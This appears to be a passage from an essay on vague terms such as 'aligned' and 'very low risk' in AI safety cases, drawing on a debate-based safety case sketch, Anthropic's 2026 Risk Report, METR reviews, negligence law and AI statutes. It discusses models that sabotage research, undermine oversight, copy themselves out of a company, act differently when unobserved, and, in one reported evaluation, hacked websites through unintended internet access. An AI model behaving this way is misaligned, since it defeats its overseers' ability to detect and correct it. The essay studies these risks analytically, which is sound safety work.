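A safety case makes a top-level claim about a system, such as "M60 is safe enough to draft letters". It breaks this claim into subclaims that should together establish it, and supports the subclaims with evidence. The case also has to describe its context, because a model that is safe enough to draft letters may not be safe enough for live systems.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers a hypothetical AI company that uses a slightly superhuman model to do AI research. The model could sabotage the research, for instance by producing false results. People can't easily check such a model's work, so the company trains it by debate. One copy of the model breaks an answer into smaller claims, another copy assigns each claim a probability, and the company rewards both based on human judgements of parts of the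 debate. If the rewards are well designed, honesty is the best strategy for both copies.

| Part | In the debate sketch | Vague words |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The model won't act on its own in ways that could lead to egregious harm, although it is able to | "egregious", "could lead to" |
| Context | Research inside the company, where a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage | "small" |
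| Subclaims | The model is good at debate; it is therefore mostly honest; it won't become significantly less honest in use; the setting tolerates some errors | "good", "mostly", "significantly", "some" |
| Evidence | Tests showing that the model didn't pass up substantial reward in training | "substantial" |

"Egregious" can generate its own sorites series. Suppose the model falsifies a result and delays a safety project. A one-day delay is not egregious harm and a ten-year delay probably is, but no single extra day seems to make the harm egregious.

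The description of the context is more exact than it looks. A setting is low-stakes if *ρk* is small compared with the total value at stake, where *ρ* is the most that a single decision can lose and *k* is the number of decisions the model makes before the company retrains it. If a bad decision costs at most $100 and the company retrains the model after every 1,000 decisions, *ρk* is $100,000. That is small for a project worth $1 billion and large for one worth $200,000. For a project worth $2 million, it is 5% of the total, and people who know all these figures could still disagree about whether that is small.

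Buhl and colleagues also avoid the need to define "scheming", a notoriously vague word. A model might never try certain strategies in training, so that training can't reinforce them. To rule this out, the company would need evidence only that the model isn't passing up substantial reward, which is closer to something it can measure. Nobody yet knows how to get this evidence reliably, and Buhl and colleagues concede that a strong argument of this kind isn't currently possible.

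### Anthropic's eight claims

The misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report has much the same structure, and it concerns real models, mainly Mythos 5 and a somewhat stronger internal one called Model 2. The report's definition of misalignment, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, applies to a single computation that a model performs in a particular context. The computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the model's output and "a reasonable person with full understanding of the situation" would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with Anthropic's constitution for its models.

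Under this definition, some of M60's computations are misaligned, but M60 as a whole is neither aligned nor misaligned. Anthropic therefore doesn't have to say how many lapses would make a model misaligned. The definition also assumes that the reasonable person has full understanding, so if reasonable people disagree about a computation, either it is a borderline case or they want different things from the model. Mowshowitz would also require that the person find the computation unjustified on reflection, because sometimes every available option breaks some rule.

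The word "pervasive" is also vague about quantity. Pervasive misalignment occurs over a broad range of inputs, so Anthropic would expect to see it in training or testing. Context-dependent misalignment occurs only under conditions narrow enough that the company could plausibly miss it. If Anthropic gave M60 only 100 high-stakes test runs, it would have a 55% chance of seeing no lapse at all. With 1,000 runs, the chance would be 0.2%. So the same model might count as context-dependently misaligned after a short test and pervasively misaligned after a long one. Mowshowitz also doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous, since a model might be misaligned whenever it is confident nobody is testing it.

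The argument has eight claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately. Much of the rest depends on this, because Anthropic treats finding no evidence of sabotage as evidence that there was none. Claims 2 to 6 concern three kinds of misalignment: known, unknown and pervasive, and unknown and context-dependent. For each kind, Anthropic breaks the risk down into the probability of the misalignment, the catastrophic harm it would do and the share of that harm the company would fail to prevent. Claim 7 is that Anthropic has considered enough ways for misalignment to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic lists eight, including a model copying itself out of the company and a model undermining safety research. Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

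### Where "very low" ends

Anthropic rates these factors in words rather than numbers, so they can't be multiplied directly. To see how much the wording matters, suppose that on a strict reading "very low" means at most 0.1%, "low" at most 1% and "somewhat low" at most 10%, and that on a loose reading the limits are 1%, 10% and 40%. This table gives expected harm as a percentage of one catastrophe, assuming that unknown pervasive misalignment would cause a whole catastrophe if nobody stopped it.

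| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's ratings | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm low (Claim 2); unprevented share low (Claim 5) | 0.01% | 1% |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Probability very low (Claim 3); unprevented share somewhat low (Claim 6) | 0.01% | 0.4% |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Expected harm low (Claim 4); unprevented share low (Claim 5) | 0.01% | 1% |
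| Total | | 0.03% | 2.4% |

On the strict reading, the total is at most 0.03%, which is "very low". On the loose reading, it could be as high as 2.4%, which is above the 1% limit for "very low", so the claims support only "low". Two readers could therefore accept all the claims and disagree about which rating follows.

The rating has changed over time. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In its April 2026 update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic called it "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August, the rating rose to "low". The first increase in risk left the rating at "very low", and it isn't obvious why the next one changed it to "low".

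SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic argued that its claims made the risk from the listed pathways very low, but rated this risk "only low due to increased uncertainty". So the higher rating may reflect less confidence in the argument as well as more danger. Mowshowitz also points out that Claim 8 would have forced the change anyway, because a total can't be lower than one of its parts. The subject may also have shifted slightly, since Anthropic called the corresponding section of its February report "Sabotage", while the August section is about "misalignment in high-stakes settings".

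The definitions that Mowshowitz discusses cover kinds of misalignment, but not ratings such as "very low". If nothing else settles where "very low" ends, Anthropic has to choose a boundary, and outsiders can't tell whether it chose the same one in February and August. The April comparison doesn't have this problem, because "higher than for previous models" can be true wherever "very low" ends, just as M60 is more aligned than M61 wherever "aligned" ends.

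### The right rating from the wrong argument

Jurkovic and colleagues at METR reviewed the August argument in October. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They still called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

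These verdicts are consistent because risk is a product of probabilities, and one small probability can keep it low. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and a 1% chance that it could cause a catastrophe if it were. The risk is 0.2%, which is "low" on the strict reading above and "very low" on the loose one. But someone who gives severe misalignment a 20% chance has not ruled it out. If the next model is more capable and the 1% becomes 30%, the risk rises to 6%, even though the model is no more likely to be misaligned. A reader told only that the risk is "low" can't tell which factor is keeping it down, and capability is the factor developers are working hardest to increase.

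A reviewer can also accept a conclusion for reasons that the developer didn't give. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several subclaims weak. METR was confident partly because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Its review of Anthropic's February argument about automated R&D also accepted the rating based on outside evidence.

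In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) complains that AI companies' claims about these risks are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence so that readers can form their own views. Readers could then apply their own boundary for "low" risk instead of guessing at the company's, though the evidence wouldn't determine where "low" ends.

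### A word that changes between steps

Suppose the developer of M60 offers this argument:

1. M60 is aligned.
2. Aligned models don't need monitoring.
3. Therefore M60 doesn't need monitoring.

Suppose also that, in this setting, models with 40 or more lapses in 10,000 runs need monitoring and models with fewer don't. Premise 1 is true on the acceptable cut-offs from 61 to 200. Premise 2 is true only on those from 11 to 40, because any higher cut-off would count some models that need monitoring as aligned. No acceptable cut-off makes both premises true, and the conclusion is false.

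A reviewer who checks a safety case one premise at a time can easily miss a shift in the meaning of "aligned". She reads the word loosely in one premise and strictly in another, and each reading is reasonable. Philosophers call this mistake equivocation. People usually notice it when a word is ambiguous, because its meanings are far apart. The readings of a vague word are so close together that she may not realize she has switched.

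The debate sketch by Buhl and colleagues guards well against this mistake by stating its subclaims in symbols as well as words. In words, the subclaims are that the model is "mostly honest" and that the setting tolerates "some errors". Both could be true even if the model makes mistakes in 0.6% of cases and the setting tolerates only 0.3%. The symbolic versions are that the model makes mistakes in at most a fraction *ε′* of cases after training, that this fraction won't rise above *ε* in use, and that the model can't cause unacceptable outcomes at an error rate of *ε*. Anyone who sets *ε* at 0.6% in one subclaim has to defend the same figure in the next. The symbol doesn't help if "mistake" changes its meaning, for example from a wrong answer in training to a damaging action in use.

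Mowshowitz makes a similar criticism of the August argument. He thinks its case that a danger is unlikely tends to cover only the clearest or strongest form of that danger. For example, he accepts Claim 2 only if "harm" means active catastrophic harm, since known misalignment does a lot of smaller harm. A customer who stopped checking the model's work after reading that the expected harm from known misalignment is low would be using "harm" in a broader sense.

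### Ten premises that are almost true

Even if every word keeps its meaning, small shortfalls in the truth of the premises can add up, as in a sorites argument. Suppose a safety case needs ten premises, each 0.95 true. Łukasiewicz's rule guarantees only that the conclusion is at least 0.5 true, and the same bound holds for probabilities. (If the premises are independent and each is 95% likely, the chance that all ten hold is about 60%.) With twenty such premises, the guaranteed minimum falls to zero. A reviewer who accepts each premise because it is nearly true can therefore approve a case whose conclusion is far from true.

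In part of Claim 5, Anthropic argues that a model trying to cause a catastrophe from inside the company would likely have to make many attempts, that many of them would likely happen where monitors could see them, that the company would likely notice at least one, and that it would then likely prevent the harm. If each step is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole chain is only 41% likely. For the chain to be 80% likely, each step has to be about 95% likely. So "likely" has to mean a higher probability in the steps than in the conclusion. Mowshowitz particularly doubts that the company would notice an attempt. In one of Anthropic's own evaluations, a model had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites three times, and the company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

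Shortfalls don't accumulate when each premise supports the conclusion separately. Claim 3, that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, rests on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments that deliberately trained models to misbehave, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. If each line had an independent 30% chance of failing to reveal such misalignment, all four would fail less than 1% of the time. Buhl and colleagues make the same point about combining flawed but independent arguments. But these four lines aren't fully independent, because a model with strong covert capabilities could make several of them misleading at once. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

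### As low as reasonably practicable

Older safety-critical industries also have to decide what "safe enough" means. British law often requires employers to reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable", and the classic account of this test is in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). A miner had died when the side of an underground road gave way. The Coal Board argued that shoring up all its roads would cost too much, but the Court of Appeal held that it had to consider the danger on each road. Lord Justice Asquith said that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The employer may leave the risk in place only if it shows that these would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

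In 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, published numerical guidelines for tolerable risk. It treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for the public. It treats a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. A risk between these limits is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable.

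A developer could use 11 and 200 lapses in 10,000 runs as the edges of a similar middle band. M60 would then be safe enough only if making it safer would cost grossly more than it was worth. Suppose customers give M60 a million high-stakes runs a year and each lapse does $1,000 of harm. Retraining it until it behaves like M30 would prevent 3,000 lapses, or $3 million of harm, each year. The developer should retrain M60 if that costs $4 million, which is more than one year's benefit but not grossly more. It needn't if retraining costs $300 million. There is no obvious point between those figures at which the cost becomes grossly disproportionate. But the burden of proof is on the developer, so it has to retrain M60 in a borderline case. If retraining later becomes cheaper, M60 may no longer be safe enough, even if the model hasn't changed.

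This works for lapses that are frequent enough to count, but it is harder to apply to catastrophes. Engineers can estimate the risk of many industrial accidents from records of how often parts fail, and there is no comparable record of severe misalignment. The British numbers are still a useful check on the phrase "very low". The regulator considers an accident that could kill 50 or more people intolerable if its chance exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The strict total in the table above, 0.03%, is about 1 in 3,300, so it would be intolerable as the yearly chance of such an accident, although it counts as "very low" even on the strict reading.

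### Are these really safety cases?

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. In other industries, engineers start the case when they start the design and revise it until the system is retired. Alignment safety cases mostly justify deploying a finished model on the grounds that testers found nothing wrong with it. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests. They also criticize some cases for not explaining how the evidence supports the claim, as in a published template where evidence is linked directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Cases like this can become what critics call "paper safety", documents that merely confirm a decision somebody has already made.

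The criticism about timing applies less well to the debate sketch, because the sketch's central evidence is a theory of how training produces honesty, and training continues while the model is in use. Anthropic's argument also covers how it trained its models and how its own staff use them, and the company updates the argument every few months. Feakins and colleagues add that the reason for using safety cases in AI disappears if none of the relevant techniques carry over. But they note that all the papers they surveyed draw on the older methods or literature in some form, so their point seems to be a reason to borrow more from that work rather than to stop using the term "safety case".

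Safety engineers also use vague terms, such as "acceptably safe", but they normally set an acceptable level of risk as part of the risk assessment behind the safety case. If Anthropic similarly defined "low" and "very low" risk, using numbers or agreed example cases, readers could tell whether a new rating reflected a change in the risk or only in how the company used the words.

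## How courts apply reasonableness and negligence

Courts have applied words such as "reasonable" and "prudent" for centuries without attaching numbers to them. Even when a word is vague, they have to decide whether the defendant must pay. Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A rule fixes its test in advance, as a speed limit of 65 miles per hour does. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves someone to decide in each case what meets it. Negligence law uses a standard of reasonable care, which courts have several ways of narrowing.

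### A haystack in Shropshire

Someone who sues for negligence normally has to prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and damage. Breach depends on whether the defendant took reasonable care. *Vaughan v. Menlove*, which an English court decided in 1837, is an early case on what reasonable care means. Menlove had stacked hay near the edge of his land, close to Vaughan's two cottages. Badly stacked hay can heat up and catch fire. People warned Menlove repeatedly over five weeks, but he had insurance and said "he would chance it". He did make a chimney through the stack, which may have made things worse. The stack caught fire, and the flames spread to his barn and stables and then destroyed the cottages.

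The judges had little difficulty finding duty, causation and damage. People had to use their property without damaging their neighbours', the fire had destroyed the cottages, and Chief Justice Tindal thought Menlove had caused it as much as if he had put a candle to the hay. The main dispute was about breach. The trial judge had told the jury to compare Menlove's caution with that of a prudent man, and Menlove's lawyers objected that this standard was too uncertain. They wanted the jury to ask whether he had honestly followed his own best judgement, because he shouldn't be liable for lacking "the highest order of intelligence".

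Tindal answered that their test would "leave so vague a line as to afford no rule at all", since judgement varies between people as much as the length of their feet. Each side called the other's test vague, but Tindal was objecting to variation between people. A test of honest effort could give one clear answer for Menlove and another for a cleverer man, so Vaughan would not know how much care to expect from his neighbour. The prudent-man test removes this problem but still has borderline cases. Menlove was clearly careless after five weeks of warnings, and would clearly have been careful if he had moved the hay after the first, but there is no obvious day in between on which waiting became careless.

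The prudent man became today's "reasonable person". Courts imagine this person in the defendant's position, with roughly the information the defendant had or should have had. Anthropic's definition of misalignment also uses a reasonable person, but one who fully understands the situation. A model could therefore be misaligned under that definition even if its developer took reasonable care, for instance if no reasonable test would have revealed the problem.

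### What a precaution costs

Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case in the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, is the best-known attempt to say what reasonable care depends on. In January 1944, a tug's deckhand and a harbourmaster adjusted the lines that held a row of six barges to a pier in New York Harbor. The barges broke loose, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in one of them, the *Anna C*, which sank with its cargo of flour. The bargee, whose job was to look after the barge, had left 21 hours earlier. If he had been aboard, he could have discovered the leak, and two nearby tugs could have kept the barge afloat with their pumps. The court had to decide whether leaving the barge unattended was careless.

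Hand wrote that the owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who fails to take the precautions is liable if B is less than P times L.

An invented example shows how the test works, since the opinion gives no figures. Suppose a company uses M60 for 10,000 high-stakes runs a month on its customers' live systems. One in 20 unsanctioned actions deletes records, which costs the customer $20,000. Having a person approve every change would cost the company $2 a run and prevent 90% of the deletions. M60 will take about 60 unsanctioned actions a month and cause three deletions, or $60,000 of harm. The approval step would prevent $54,000 of that harm and cost $20,000, so the company is negligent if it leaves the step out. With M5, the step would prevent only $4,500 of harm,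 so leaving it out is reasonable. The line falls between M22, for which the step prevents $19,800 of harm, and M23, for which it prevents $20,700.

This looks like the cut-off that nobody could find for "aligned", but it is a cut-off for requiring one precaution at one price. If approval cost 20 cents a run, leaving it out would be negligent even with M5, which is clearly aligned. The line also moves with the estimate of harm. If a deletion costs $10,000, the step becomes necessary at M45, and if it costs $40,000, at M12. When a lapse exposes a private message instead of deleting a file, reasonable people may disagree by more than that about how bad it is. (Britain's "as low as reasonably practicable" test would probably require the step for M20 too, since $20,000 is not grossly disproportionate to $18,000 of harm.)

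Hand thought that algebra might "possibly" help to bring out the idea, but he did no arithmetic and instead listed considerations on each side. A bargee was needed aboard because the harbour was crowded, the January days were short, and people were working in wartime haste. But he also wrote that a barge "must not be the bargee's prison". He concluded that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, unless the man had an excuse, and left open what the owner had to do at night.

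The court decided breach as a yes-or-no question, but it could divide the damages. The owner of the *Anna C*, the company responsible for the deckhand, and the company responsible for the harbourmaster each bore a third of the loss from the sinking. These fractions reflect the number of parties at fault, not how careless each one was.

### Custom, statutes and earlier decisions

Defendants often argue that everyone in their business does the same. Judge Learned Hand dealt with that defence in the Second Circuit's *The TJ Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a gale sank one barge from each tow. A weather station broadcast forecasts twice a day, but the tugs' radios, which belonged to the masters personally, weren't working. Four other tows had already taken shelter, some after hearing a milder forecast than the one the two tugs missed. Only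 one towing line supplied its tugs with radios.

Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts ultimately decide what care is required. He didn't need to go that far to decide the case, because there was no settled custom about radios. He only had to hold that the owners who thought a radio necessary were right. Custom is evidence of what reasonable care requires, and sometimes strong evidence. In *Carroll Towing*, Hand allowed that it might settle whether a bargee could go ashore at night.

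Statutes can narrow the standard further. In most American states, someone who breaks a safety statute without an excuse has breached the duty of care, provided the statute was meant to prevent that kind of accident. In other states, breaking it is only evidence of negligence. In *The TJ Hooper*, a federal law required some ships to carry radio transmitters, but Hand found it irrelevant because a transmitter is for calling for help, not for hearing a forecast. Obeying a statute may not be enough to avoid negligence. In a 1934 case about a railway crossing, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that a railway that knows of a special danger may have to do more than sound the bell or whistle required by statute.

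Earlier decisions also help by ruling out some ways of drawing the line, though they leave others open. Before stating his formula, Hand reviewed 13 cases about unattended vessels, the oldest from 1843, and found "no general rule". Courts had blamed a bargee who went ashore for breakfast while dockworkers were likely to cast off his lines, but not one who was away from nine in the morning until half past one on his own business. Still, if leaving for breakfast was careless in the first bargee's position, leaving for the whole day would have been careless too.

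### When drivers had to get out and look

Once courts have decided enough similar cases, they may want to replace the standard with a rule. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes tried to do this in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927). A train hit and killed Nathan Goodman as he drove a truck over a railway crossing. A building had blocked his view until he was about 20 feet from the first rail. His widow won before a jury, but the Supreme Court reversed the judgment. Holmes wrote that a driver who can't otherwise be sure whether a train is dangerously near must stop and get out of his vehicle. He acknowledged that juries usually decide what counts as due care, but thought that when a standard is clear, courts should lay it down "once for all".

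The rule lasted seven years, until *Pokora v. Wabash Railway* in 1934. John Pokora, an ice dealer in Springfield, Illinois, was driving his truck across four tracks. A line of boxcars on the nearest track hid the main line. He had stopped, looked and listened, and had heard neither bell nor whistle, but a passenger train hit him. The lower courts held that his own carelessness barred his claim.

Justice Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the Supreme Court, explained why getting out might not have helped. A train moving at 30 miles an hour covers a quarter of a mile in 30 seconds, so it could arrive while the driver was walking back to his seat. Pokora also had nowhere good to leave the truck, because someone might have shunted the boxcars into it on the nearest track, and if he had left it at the kerb, what he saw would have been out of date by the time he drove across. Cardozo warned against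 turning standards of behaviour into rules that custom doesn't support, and few drivers ever got out to look. He accepted the result in Goodman's case, because Goodman had a clear view of the train for 18 feet, but he limited the rule. He didn't decide whether drivers must always stop, which state courts disagreed about.

Holmes's rule was not very exact, because "dangerously near" and "sure" both have borderline cases. Its main fault was that it gave the wrong result at many crossings, and more precision would not have fixed that.

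Under *Pokora*, a judge may declare a driver negligent only if the negligence is so obvious that "rational and candid minds" couldn't deny it. Otherwise the jury decides, like the panel that decides about models in the middle band. A jury has to reach a verdict, but it usually gives no reasons, and another jury can decide a similar case differently.

Burdens of proof help when facts are missing. The railway had to prove that Pokora was careless, but it hadn't shown how long his truck was or where the train was when he might have seen it, and Cardozo counted these gaps against it. A burden can also settle a borderline case. If jurors know everything about the crossing and still can't say that Pokora was careless, the railway's defence fails. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin suggested a similar principle for vague laws in general, which treats a statement as false if it isn't true. This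 gives every borderline case an answer, but somebody still has to decide which cases are borderline.

### Montana's missing speed limit

From 1955 to 1974, and again from 1995, Montana had no numerical daytime speed limit on open highways. Drivers could go no faster than was "reasonable and proper" given the traffic, their brakes, the road and the view ahead. In March 1996, a patrolman followed Rudy Stanko for eight miles at a steady 85 miles an hour and gave him a ticket. Stanko's sports car was nearly new, the road was dry and there was almost no traffic. But the road was narrow and hilly, with no shoulders and occasional bumps from frost.

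In *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), four of the Montana Supreme Court's seven justices held that the speed law was void for vagueness. This American doctrine derives from the constitutional right to due process. The Montana court quoted the federal Supreme Court's explanation that a criminal statute must let ordinary people understand what it forbids, and must not encourage arbitrary or discriminatory enforcement. The federal court considered the second requirement more important, because without guidelines police officers, prosecutors and juries can follow "their personal predilections".

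The Montana justices thought the speed law failed both tests. About 190 officers were on the road, each using their own judgement. The statute listed factors such as traffic and brakes but didn't say how to weigh them. Ranking AI models that fail in different ways raises the same problem. At the hearing, when a justice asked how fast someone could drive a new car on a clear, dry road with light traffic and be sure of obeying the law, the attorney general answered that it depends.

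That answer probably hurt the attorney general's case more than it needed to. The justice was asking for a clearly lawful speed. Vague words have clear cases, and the attorney general could have offered 50 miles an hour. He didn't need to name the highest reasonable speed on a given road, which nobody can do, just as nobody can name the last aligned model. Few laws would be valid if they had to supply such a number. But an official who can't name even one clearly lawful speed leaves drivers with no way to be sure they are obeying the law.

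The judges disagreed even about whether Stanko's case was borderline, which is an example of higher-order vagueness. Two dissenters thought that 85 mph was clearly unreasonable on a road where farm vehicles might appear beyond the next hill, and that he therefore had no standing to complain that the law was vague in other cases. The majority thought that driving at that speed wasn't clearly forbidden. The third dissenter, the chief justice, observed that drivers had apparently understood the law for 43 years.

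The majority left Montana's laws against careless and reckless driving in place, although "careless" is vague too. The justices distinguished punishing people for endangering others from punishing them for speed alone. In practice, a legislature can also easily put a number on speed but not on carelessness. The ruling doesn't undermine ordinary negligence claims either, because the doctrine the justices applied concerns criminal statutes, and a negligent defendant usually pays damages rather than facing criminal punishment.

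Montana's attorney general planned to ask legislators for a limit of 75 miles an hour on interstate highways, according to Deseret News' *Montana's Speed Law Too Vague, Court Says* (1998). KMPT's *Farewell to the Man Who Gave Montana a Speed Limit* reports that the legislature adopted numerical limits the next year. By 2023, the limit was 80 on interstates outside larger towns and, on most other highways, 70 by day and 65 by night. Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions* (2023) defines "daytime" as half an hour before sunrise to half an hour after sunset. But the legislature also kept the requirement that drivers go no faster than is "reasonable and prudent", so a driver doing 65 on ice can break the law without exceeding the limit. Officers can be certain that a driver over the limit is going too fast, and the "reasonable and prudent" standard covers conditions that the limit doesn't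 account for.

### Core, penumbra and the cost of precision

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described legal words as having a core of settled meaning and a penumbra where it is uncertain whether they apply. A law that bans vehicles from a park clearly applies to cars, but it is unclear whether it applies to bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart thought that judges have to use discretion in the penumbra, and that this can be an advantage because legislators can't foresee every case. Some penumbral cases don't involve vagueness in the philosophical sense. A toy car may be a hard case because the purpose of the ban is unclear, and learning the purpose could settle it. A series of ever larger motorized scooters is more like the series of models.

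Endicott (1997) went further, arguing in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication* that courts frequently can't decide a case just by giving effect to the law's requirements, and that they can't always decide like cases alike. The series from M0 to M1000 illustrates the second claim. Suppose customers sue over every model, and courts find for the developer of M0 and against the developer of M1000. Somewhere in between, two almost identical cases must have different results. Endicott thought judges have a separate duty to resolve disputes that the law leaves unresolved, which seems right, since the parties still need an answer. He didn't conclude that the rule of law is impossible.

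Epistemicists would say that a defendant who loses a borderline case may have broken a law whose limit he couldn't have known, while supervaluationists would say that the judge decided whether his act was illegal after he had acted. Either way, he had no fair warning, which is a good reason to be more cautious about vague words in criminal law than in civil suits over damages.

Louis Kaplow, a lawyer and economist, asked in 1992 when it is worth writing a rule instead of a standard. In his analysis, rules cost more to write, because somebody has to work out their content in advance. Standards cost more to use, because people need advice before they act and courts have to work out the content afterwards. Suppose a rule costs $1 million to write and $1,000 for each dispute, and a standard costs $100,000 to write and $10,000 for each dispute. The rule is cheaper if there are more than 100 disputes.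 Speeding happens constantly and in similar conditions, so a rule makes sense. Negligence law has to cover accidents involving haystacks, barges and countless other things. Most kinds of accident are rare, so writing a rule for each would be wasteful. Railway crossings are a harder case, because drivers use them all the time but the crossings vary so much.

None of this shows that vagueness itself is useful. Lanius (2021), in *What Is the Value of Vagueness?*, examined nine arguments that it is useful in ordinary conversation and found that they all fail, often because the benefits they describe come from generality instead. For example, someone who has forgotten that an earthquake killed 324,542 people may remember that it killed "many". But "more than 1,000" would also be easy to remember, and it has no borderline cases. The only use of vagueness that Lanius found promising is manipulating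 people with slippery-slope arguments.

Lanius's point also applies to reasonable care, though he was not writing about law. The phrase is useful because it covers both haystacks and barges and takes account of the circumstances. Hand's formula does the same, and it gives an exact cut-off once B, P and L are known. An exact limit can also make people as careful as an uncertain one, though a defender of vague law might credit the uncertainty. A driver who could get a ticket anywhere between 70 and 90 will probably stay near 70, but a limit of 70 would have the same effect, and drivers would know what it was.

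A better argument for vague laws is that borderline cases leave decisions to people who will know more later. Montana's legislators couldn't inspect every road, but a patrolman can see the one in front of him. However, the benefit comes from the power to decide later, which legislators could grant openly without using a vague word. *Vagueness and the Law* tests whether epistemicism, or a rival theory on which vague words are only partly defined, can account for the usefulness of some vague laws. The rival theory seems to explain delegation better, since epistemicism has the same trouble here as with the invented word "brownrate", whose meaning a court wanted to leave open. Hrafn Asgeirsson thinks vagueness in law is sometimes good but people shouldn't overestimate its value.

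*Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law* denies that evaluative words like "reasonable" are vague in the philosophical sense. It defends these words because they may treat people as intelligent agents who can think about what to do, but it concedes that citizens and officials may apply them differently, which was the complaint in Montana. But "a reasonable speed" does seem vague in the philosophical sense. Somebody could know every fact about Stanko's car and the road and still not know whether 85 miles an hour was reasonable, and adding one mile an hour never seems to turn a reasonable speed into an unreasonable one. The word can be both evaluative and vague, and its usefulness may come entirely from being evaluative.

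### Judging models as courts judge people

Several of these devices would work for decisions about models. A company can assign the burden of proof and send borderline cases to a panel. It can also publish clear cases, which Montana's attorney general failed to do, so that developers know a model like M5 will pass. *The TJ Hooper* suggests that competitors' failure to monitor their models shouldn't excuse a developer from monitoring its own.

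A court deciding negligence judges how a company acted, while "aligned" describes a model. Two companies could both use M60, one with an approval step for every change and the other with none, and a court could find only the second negligent. So a court can often rule without deciding whether M60 is aligned. But a finding that M60's developer was careful does little to help a customer predict what M60 will do without the approval step.

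Courts also usually decide after something has gone wrong. The judges in *Carroll Towing* knew how the *Anna C* had sunk and what would have saved her, so they had to consider only a few precautions. Someone deciding whether to release M60 has to consider accidents that haven't happened, in settings that nobody has tried. Hindsight can also mislead courts, because people who know that an accident happened tend to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand.

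The courts' use of precedent would be harder to copy. Hand could draw on a century of decisions about absent bargees, and barges had changed little between 1843 and 1944. AI developers replace their models within months and often keep part of the evidence for a release decision secret. A panel could still build a useful record by publishing its reasons for each borderline decision. The record would be most useful for models that differ only in how often they misbehave, as in the series. A decision to pass the hypothetical model P would be little help in judging Q, which fails in different ways.

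Finally, a court can end a dispute. After the last appeal, Menlove had to pay for the cottages whether or not he agreed that he had been careless. A developer can let its own panel make the final decision on releasing M60, but that decision doesn't bind an outside evaluator, who can still say that M60 isn't aligned.

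## Definitions and thresholds in AI law

A panel's decision about M60 binds only the developer that set up the panel, but a legislature can write a test that binds every developer. So far, the main tests that legislators in the European Union, California and New York have written for advanced AI models don't include whether a model is aligned. The EU's AI Act contains the phrase "alignment with human intent" only in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles and impose no duties of their own. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, refers to aligning incentives and aligning a definition with federal law, but not to aligning models.

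These legislators instead used an exact trigger, mainly the amount of computation used to train a model, to determine which developers have special duties. They defined the duties themselves in vaguer words, such as "material" and "reasonable". M5 and M1000 differ only in how often they misbehave, so they took the same amount of computation to train, and a trigger of this kind applies to both or neither.

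### Systemic risk in the European Union

The AI Act has a class for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act's text on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines this as a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and has "a significant impact on the Union market". According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model belongs in the class if technical tools such as benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

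*Recital 111*, an explanatory paragraph reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. "Most advanced" has borderline cases, because it could cover the best three models or the best ten. The standard also rises as models improve, so a model that led the field two years ago could stop meeting the definition without becoming any safer.

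A provider would find this test alone hard to apply, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (steps of arithmetic). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this figure.

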